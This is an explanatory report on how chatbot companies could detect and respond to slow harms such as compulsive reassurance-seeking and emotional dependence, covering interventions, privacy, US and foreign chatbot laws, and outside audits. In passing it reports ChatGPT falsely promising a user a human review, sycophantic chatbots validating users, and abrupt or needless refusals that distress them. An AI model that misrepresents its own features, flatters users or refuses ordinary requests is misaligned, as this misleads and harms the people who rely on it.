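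A company could use those answers to make its simulated users react more realistically. It could also keep each model's test scores and compare them with what it later finds in staggered releases. If the models that did worse in simulation also led to more dependence among real users, the company would have some reason to trust the test. Since a company releases only a few major models a year, that record will take years to build.

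## What to do when monitoring finds a problem

On night 11, Ruth's count of repeated questions reaches ten, and the looping monitor flags her. Most such flags will be wrong, so the company's response has to be tolerable for someone flagged by mistake, such as a student revising for an exam.

### Why a hotline banner does not fit

Crisis hotlines are meant for people in immediate danger. Ruth isn't, and a volunteer would probably reassure her, as the chatbot already does. If the hotline banner appeared every night, she would get used to dismissing it, and might do the same if she ever did become suicidal.

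Many people decline a referral even in a real crisis. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. The scripted user then declined up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always repeated it through the tenth. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

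The chatbots that gave up sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support, which could make the problem worse for someone who is becoming dependent. The study used a scripted user, so it can't show which approach gets more people to accept help. But a person attached to a chatbot will often prefer to keep talking to it, so a company has to plan for what happens after that person declines help.

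### Seven possible responses

The table runs roughly from the least to the most intrusive response.

| Response | Evidence that it works | Who bears the cost of a false alarm | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model for everyone | It can improve replies, but the effect on users is unclear | All users, slightly | Belief drift, dependence |
| Adjust replies in one conversation | Simulations only | A user who gets a guarded answer to an innocent question | Looping, belief drift |
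| Tell the user about a pattern | Trials of general warnings, with mixed results | A user who feels watched or accused | Looping, dependence |
| Suggest a break | Apparently no trial in chatbots | A user who loses a few seconds | Dependence with long sessions |
| Limit memory or session length | One trial of memory, which mostly made no difference | A user in the middle of a long project | Belief drift in very long chats |
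| Offer contact with a trusted person | No published results | The user, and a friend who worries for nothing | Severe dependence or drift, with prior consent |
| Refer to human review | In use for crises, unproven for slow harm | A user whose private chats a stranger reads | Severe belief drift |

### Changing what the chatbot writes

The company can retrain the model without identifying anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large improvements in their models' replies about emotional reliance and relationships, though neither has shown that users became less dependent. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also planned to have ChatGPT ask questions instead of giving direct advice on decisions such as breakups. This might help people who delegate their judgment, unless they take the decision to another chatbot.

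Adjusting replies for one user is more targeted. For example, Shimgekar and colleagues' delusion scores made chatbots more cautious in simulations. The note about earlier answers would similarly adjust the chatbot's replies to Ruth.

Users may resent such adjustments if the company hides them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system might switch models partway through an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In Wu's study of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, an older model, about 8% of those with interpretable content were mainly about hidden switching and similar interventions. A sentence explaining why a reply is different would at least let a wrongly flagged user object.

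### Warning the user

Researchers have tested warnings in chatbots, with discouraging results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, and were slightly less inclined to use it again. But the banner didn't significantly change how convinced they were that they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

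The trial can't rule out a small benefit, and it covered only one eight-turn conversation. The lower intention to return is a mildly encouraging sign about dependence, but nobody checked whether people actually stayed away.

Labelling a chatbot as AI seems to do even less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale whether or not the chatbot carried the label, even though 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade people did reduce persuasion, but this is hard to apply to Ruth's case because her chatbot isn't meant to persuade her of anything.

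Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might even hurt them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and that the reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. This hypothesis is a good reason to test reminders before sending them to everyone.

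A message about a user's own pattern, such as "You have asked this on ten of the last eleven nights," is harder to dismiss than a general warning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that generic labels may fail because people don't think the risk applies to them. There appears to be no trial of such personal messages in chatbots, and insight alone may not be enough, as it wasn't for many of the Claude users whom Anthropic found seeking reassurance. The message should therefore also offer the user something else to do.

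### Suggesting breaks and setting limits

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced "gentle reminders" to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025). No published trial appears to have tested break reminders in chatbots. OpenAI's figure for teenagers has no comparison group.

The closest evidence comes from a trial of a much stronger intervention. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person,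 but their general well-being didn't change significantly.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although almost three in ten participants didn't answer that survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. A five-minute pause is unlikely to lead people to do that.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who are dependent. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest. The benefit was greater for people who had had an account for longer, but not for those who spent more time on AI each day, so session length may be a poor trigger for a reminder.

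Session length would be a poor trigger for Ruth, who might stay for only five minutes. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits instead of session length. By that measure alone, Ruth's ninety nights would count as a success.

Limiting session length could help with belief drift by stopping the chatbot from building on its own earlier endorsements. It would also make long projects harder, for example for a novelist who loses the context of a manuscript. Limits could make looping worse. If Ruth's chatbot has no record of its earlier answers, it will reassure her as if she were asking for the first time.

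### Bringing in another person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells users that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason but no chat details.

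OpenAI hasn't announced a version for slow harm, and an automatic alert would be hard to justify. A friend who learns that a user may be suicidal knows to call immediately, but it's less clear what he should do if told that she may rely on ChatGPT too much. She might also find the message humiliating. The suggested conversation starters are more promising because the user decides whether to send anything. If they lead her to talk to a friend again, they also address the dependence directly.

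Reviewing every flagged case by hand would take too many people. The illustrative weekly check described earlier flagged 11,335 of every million users. If a reviewer can read 50 cases a day, five days a week, the company needs about 45 reviewers per million users, or about 36,000 for a chatbot with 800 million. Reviewers should see only cases that a second, stricter check has confirmed and that a milder response has failed to resolve.

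The company also shouldn't let its chatbot promise a review that won't happen, as ChatGPT did to Allan Brooks. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

### When refusing to talk does harm

If a cautious company has its chatbot refuse to discuss a subject after detecting a harmful pattern, the refusal may itself upset users. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, a mix of mental health professionals and people who use chatbots for support. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what the company would do with the information. Others described shame, anger or the loss of a friend.

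*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Most of the evidence for it comes from people's own accounts, which can't show how long the distress lasts. Tang and colleagues' survey participants rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones, and one user who had been furious later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. The refusals participants rated came largely from complaints in the media and on Reddit, so they were probably worse than average.

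How the chatbot declines seems to matter. Users preferred wording that blamed the system's limits instead of their behaviour, and wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. But one experienced user preferred blunt refusals because she could tell what was happening, whereas a soft change of subject felt like camouflage. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the user escalates or leaves. It recommends that the chatbot follow a refusal by acknowledging the user's view and offering a next step.

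### When the company changes or withdraws a companion

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. The share that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from 4 posts to 63. People who are upset are more likely to post, so these figures don't measure how many users suffered. In March, Replika let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

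De Freitas and colleagues then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. On a 100-point scale, their expected mourning averaged 51, compared with 8 among people who imagined an update that changed nothing. An option to restore the old companion lowered the average to 39, still well above 8. In another experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised expected mourning slightly. A company that retrains its model for everyone should expect some users to feel a loss, even if the new model is better.

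OpenAI faced similar grief over GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm. The company replaced the model in August 2025, brought it back within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest and found signs of attachment to the model in about 27% and of reliance on it for work or other practical tasks in 13%. In Wu's much larger collection, which ran to March 2026, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement.

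Both studies sampled people who had joined a campaign, so they can't show how common grief was. OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice of the retirement and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who sees such attachment as a safety problem in itself, because a model that is good at reading emotions can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the protests strengthen the case for retiring the model, but retirement does the most harm to the users who most need protecting. A company could first close the old model to new users, then give existing users several months with both models and a way to move their history to the new one. Nobody has tested this, but it would stop new attachments from forming while the old ones wind down.

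### Is this surveillance?

To notice Ruth's loop, a company has to track her fears for weeks. Ifländer and colleagues warn that detecting people's emotions can violate their privacy and lead them to censor what they express. The man who mentioned his drinking reacted similarly after one misjudged reply. If people hide their worst thoughts because they know software is scoring them, the monitor could also make the crisis classifier less effective.

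A list of users with high dependence scores is more dangerous than the raw conversations, because a thief, an advertiser or a lawyer could use it without reading anything. The fact that a company already stores the conversations is therefore a weak defense for making such a list. A better defense is that ignoring signs of dependence also harms people, and that the company can choose a method that reveals less about them.

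| Approach | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in tracking | Nobody gets a score without agreeing to it | People who don't see a problem may never sign up |
| On-device scoring, where the user's phone or computer calculates the score | The company never holds the score | Patterns across devices, and the company's ability to check for errors |
| Short retention | A leak exposes weeks of data instead of years | Changes that take months to appear |
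| Population-level fixes | Nobody is singled out | Individual help for someone like Ruth |

Population-level fixes should be the default, since they need no personal scores and reach people who would never sign up for tracking. Individual tracking is easiest to defend when the user has asked for it. Some people do want help. In Zhu and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts, 72 were mainly about coping strategies and self-help. Keeping data only briefly and scoring it on the user's device can limit what the company learns about people who opt in.

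### May adults choose an attachment that others dislike?

Tang and colleagues interviewed a woman who manages a disability and uses chatbots to save her energy for the people she can see. If she lost ChatGPT, she said, "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad." A monitor that tracked her hours of use and her expressions of affection would flag her, and a company that acted on the flag would take away something she had good reason to value. OpenAI describes its approach as "treating adults like adults", but one GPT-4o user compared the company to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate.

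Part of the answer is that the company already shaped people's choice when it decided how warm the model would be, and making it less warm is no more paternalistic than that. Kirk and colleagues also found that some people come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, and respecting people's choices doesn't require a company to encourage that wanting.

This argument can go too far, because a company could use it to dismiss any preference it dislikes as a product of its own design. A fairer test is whether the user herself objects to the habit, for instance because she has tried to cut down and failed, and the company can ask her. If she is content, it should leave her alone unless she is in danger or has lost touch with reality. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a Virginia study of possible legislation, similarly recommends targeting design features instead of content and giving users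 options that suit their preferences.

### Ruth's case, from first signal to response

Suppose that when Ruth signed up, she turned on a setting that lets the chatbot tell her about repeated questions and growing distrust. The company keeps the counts for 90 days and stores them without the text of her messages. Nobody has tested the plan proposed below.

| Night | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
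| 11 | Tenth repeat in a month | The chatbot checks for new symptoms, then refers briefly to its earlier answer |
| 18 | The repeats continue | It tells her about the pattern and asks whether she wants help with it |
| 23 | A normal heart tracing, which is new information | It explains the result fully, once |
| 51 | Another month of repeats | It suggests discussing the worry itself with her doctor or a therapist, and offers to help her tell a friend |
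| 74 | Growing doubts about her doctors | It asks what they told her and helps her write down questions for them |
| 90 | She assumes that they are hiding something | It tells her that nothing she has described supports this, and asks what makes her think so |

If the flag on night 11 is wrong, a student gets a shorter answer and can ask for the full one. On night 18, the chatbot might write: "You've asked about this twinge most nights, and my answer hasn't changed. Does asking still help?" If Ruth says no, the chatbot can offer the plan that Zaboski and colleagues suggest, starting with one question and no follow-ups. If she says she is fine, it should drop the subject for a few weeks and keep answering briefly.

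If the chatbot suggests a therapist on night 51, she may well say no. The chatbot should then ask why, which the chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' tests hardly ever did. Cost, embarrassment and fear of bad news each call for a different next step.

Ruth's case never justifies alerting a contact or having a stranger read her chats. That would change if she stopped taking prescribed medicine because she no longer trusted her doctors, or if her suspicion grew into a delusion. Any sign of a medical emergency would override the plan.

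The company could test the night 18 message by withholding it from a random half of the people who qualify for it. Two months later, it could compare how many in each half were still looping, and survey both halves about their anxiety and whether they had taken the question elsewhere. If Ruth had never switched the setting on, she would get none of these messages. Her only protection would be the company's training of the model, for all users, not to reassure people endlessly or agree without evidence that their doctors are lying.

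## Legal duties and outside checks

A company could ignore all ninety of Ruth's nights and still comply with New York's and California's chatbot laws, as long as it handled suicidal users properly and made clear that users were talking to AI. New York passed the first such law in 2025. It requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). California followed with SB 243, and by the end of July 2026 states had passed another 16 laws, many modelled on California's.

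### What the laws make companies look for

The table covers five laws. It draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The last row covers California's second law, known as Adam's Law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Law and date in force | Crisis protocol | Break reminders | Dependence | Measurement | Public reporting |
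|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, November 2025 | Detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm | None, but tells all users every three hours that they are talking to AI | None | None | None |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Refer suicidal users to crisis services | Every three hours for known minors, until January 2027 | None | Suicidal thoughts only | Protocol now, number of referrals from July 2027 |
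| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | Refer users, and do more if they stay suicidal | Every three hours for minors | Chatbot must not simulate it with minors | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm only | Protocol and number of referrals, yearly |
| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | Also covers eating disorders | None, but tells minors every hour that they are talking to AI | Limits on engagement techniques | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm only | Protocol and number of referrals |
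| California's Adam's Law, mostly July 2027 | For an imminent threat, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline | Usage reminders and default time limits for children | Chatbot must not encourage children to rely on it for emotional support | Risk assessment before release, audits by 2029 | Child safety policy and audit summary |

The entries on dependence for Oregon and Washington come from MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* and FPF's *The Rest of the West*. In both states, the provisions on dependence restrict what a chatbot may do. None of the five laws requires a company to find out which users are becoming dependent, or how many.

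California's reporting rules require only narrow measurement. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The law limits this report to referrals and protocols, so a company that wanted to disclose a rate of dependence would have to do it elsewhere. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret, since it could rise because the chatbot gained users, its classifier became more sensitive, or more people were in distress. Companies don't have to report their number of users or their classifier's error rates, which would help distinguish these explanations.

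Ruth's visits are too short to trigger a break reminder, and the rule is vague even for longer ones. Gluck notes that SB 243 requires reminders during "continuing" interactions but doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the timer.

Some laws may not cover the chatbot Ruth uses. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026). Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. JCOTS argues that the distinction between companions and other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy, because people have come to harm with both.

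### Adam's Law

Adam's Law comes closest to addressing slow harm, though only for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT.

Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child will be able to chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Also by default, the chatbot will not use earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

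A company could meet most of these duties by testing single replies and setting a timer. For example, the law wouldn't require a company to notice that Ashton, the 17-year-old who secretly uploaded photographs of his skin for two months, kept asking. It might still protect him, because it also requires companies to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose a child.

The limit on memory doesn't prevent a company from monitoring across chats, because the law exempts information needed for a child's safety. Companies may therefore keep the kind of notes they need to detect slow harm, but they don't have to.

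Companies have to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment covers severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child". Severe dependence could qualify, but a court might decide that a loop mainly affecting children with OCD does not. The law doesn't explicitly require companies to measure these harms among real users after release.

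California's two laws seem to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's requirement for break reminders for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace it don't start until 1 July.

### Rules that come closer

Virginia's legislature considered requiring chatbot companies to look for slow harm. SB 796 would have required companies with at least 500,000 monthly users to identify when a user was developing emotional dependence and reduce the risk. HB 635 would have required companies to publish safety test results and report quarterly figures on matters such as mental health referrals. The legislature passed neither bill and sent both to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. JCOTS recommends risk assessments and incident reports, but its policy options don't include a duty to identify dependent users.

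That omission is defensible for now because such monitoring would wrongly flag many users. A duty to measure rates across all users would be easier to justify because it wouldn't require a company to single anyone out.

The SAFE BOTs Act, which has only been introduced in Congress, would require a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. A study that long could observe slow harm directly. But the bill would also block states from passing their own laws on the same matters.

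In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that went further than any of the five American laws. The draft required companies to assess users' dependence, intervene when they found signs of addiction, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, mentions harms that may accumulate over time, which helps anyone arguing that months of small effects can count as significant harm. But the ban doesn't require companies to look for such harm,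 and truthful answers about muscle pain are hard to call manipulative, even when a chatbot has given them for ninety nights.

Enforcement is another weakness. JCOTS points out that state attorneys general often lack staff and money, and that no technical agency exists to clarify vague terms such as "reasonable efforts". Federal regulators can at least demand internal information from companies. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions.

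### Can auditors or researchers check a company's figures?

Under Adam's Law, large companies must have an independent child safety audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Auditors will get access to the necessary documents, including records of how the company tested its safeguards, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. But the auditors check whether the company has adopted and followed the required policies, so a company could pass without knowing how many children depend on its chatbot. The public will see only a high-level summary.

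The final law gives outside researchers no right of access. Under an earlier version, the Attorney General would have set up a process for qualified researchers, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text doesn't include it.

Researchers therefore depend on what companies offer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which the company let three groups study people's conversations with Claude. The groups were a Stanford lab that studies social uses of language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes the pilot was the first arrangement of its kind to produce public, independent studies.

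The researchers did not see any conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Anthropic Insights, its tool for summarising groups of conversations, and gave them the resulting totals and descriptions. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

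That is meaningful independence but not verification, because Anthropic chose groups it already knew, drew the samples, ran the labelling model and made the final decision on which data to share. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groupings in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how people got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. A researcher who wanted to check Anthropic's published rate of reality distortion would have to trust the same tool and staff.

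None of the three studies was about slow harm. The Stanford study came closest to examining delegated judgment. In more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, although they usually directed the work and adapted what Claude produced. The Oxford lab found that warmth from Claude and positive feelings from users tended to appear together, but it couldn't track those users into the next month.

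#### Why the pilot could not have found Ruth

Each study drew its own random sample of conversations. If a sample includes one in every thousand conversations from a month in which Ruth has 30, the chance that it includes two or more of hers is less than 1 in 2,000. To study loops, researchers would have to sample people and include all of each person's conversations.

Longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time, would weaken the pilot's privacy protection. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that an intruder gains little by combining studies because each uses a different sample and period. The company would revisit its privacy model if it ever supported longitudinal research. Linking a person's conversations over time makes that person easier to identify. Thousands of people ask about chest pain, but perhaps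 only one asked about chest pain in March, a divorce in April and a job at a particular school in May.

Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and couldn't, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will also hide more of the rare harms. At the rate Anthropic found in 2025, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain only about 190 with severe reality distortion potential. If these were divided among many kinds of belief, most could fall in groups too small to appear in the results.

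Longitudinal research is safer if the company's own software does the counting for each account and releases only the totals. Researchers would then never see any individual's sequence of topics.

They would also have to word their questions carefully. According to the appendix, a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, so each question should allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Its advice is also not to estimate how common a harm is from the size of groups that the software forms by itself. By that advice, the group of users seeking compulsive reassurance in Anthropic's earlier study is good evidence that such users exist, but not of how many there are.

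### Conversations that users share

Researchers can ask users for their conversations instead of depending on a company. The AI Observatory, a public platform led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT Media Lab graduate, combines seven existing datasets of conversations people agreed to share. The conversations come from 5,000 users of 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and date from 2023 to 2025, according to Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel told Guo that there is "no independent source to corroborate" company reports.

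The Observatory can help check what people use chatbots for, but it is of little use for detecting slow harm. Its 24,521 conversations average about five per user, and each conversation averages three or four exchanges. A few users may have shared much more, but most histories must be too short to contain a three-month loop.

Logs that users donate directly to researchers can be far longer. The chat histories of delusional spirals were, but all 19 donors had suffered harm. The study of overreliance included a broader group of companion-app users, though many of their logs were short.

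| Source | What outsiders can examine | Main bias | Can it follow a person for months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Totals and descriptions, but no conversations | The company's own model does the labelling | No |
| AI Observatory | Real conversations with many companies' models | Willing sharers, and models from 2025 or earlier | Rarely |
| Donated logs | Real conversations, sometimes with survey answers | Donors may volunteer because they were harmed, or leave out chats that embarrass them | Yes, if they donate their full history |

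Recruiting donors at random would reduce the bias but produce few cases. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, 5,000 random donors would include seven or eight of them. Finding 100 would take about 67,000 donors. Researchers will probably need both logs from people who were harmed, to show how a harm develops, and company data, to show how common it is.

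### What a useful public report would contain

A company could publish the following for each slow harm twice a year. The figures are invented and concern looping.

| What to publish | Example | What it helps readers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per user | 0.5% of adults active in all six months looped in at least one of them | How many people are affected, since Ruth counts once instead of ninety times |
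| Duration | A third of them looped in three or more months | Whether this is a brief health scare or a lasting habit |
| Definition and method | The full rule, the labelling model and its instructions | Whether the rule works on donated logs |
| Errors | A third of flags are correct, and the check catches 80% of real cases | How far to trust the rate |
| Changes in method | Old and new classifiers run on the same month of chats | Whether a trend is real |
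| Omissions | Deleted chats, business accounts and users who opted out | Who might be missing |
| Effect of any response | Looping after two months, with and without a message about the pattern | Whether the response helps |

The row on errors matters most, because the share of users that a classifier flags can be far from the share affected. The true rate is approximately:

share of users flagged × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of real cases caught

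In the example, the classifier flagged 1.2% of users, so the estimated share of users who were looping is 1.2% × ⅓ ÷ 0.8, or 0.5%. If only one flag in ten were correct, the estimate would be 0.15%.

An outside auditor could estimate both error figures. To find the share of correct flags, the auditor could review about 500 randomly chosen flagged accounts whose owners consent. The margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, although people who consent may differ from those who refuse. To find the share of real cases caught, the auditor could secretly run 200 accounts that behave like Ruth's for several months, then ask the company which ones it flagged. The margin would be five to six points. Real users may be harder to detect than scripted ones, so the company should treat this result as a best case.

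With those margins, the company should publish its rate as "between 0.4% and 0.6%". A competitor that had never measured its own rate could publish nothing and seem safer. A law that required the same figures from every large company would remove that advantage.
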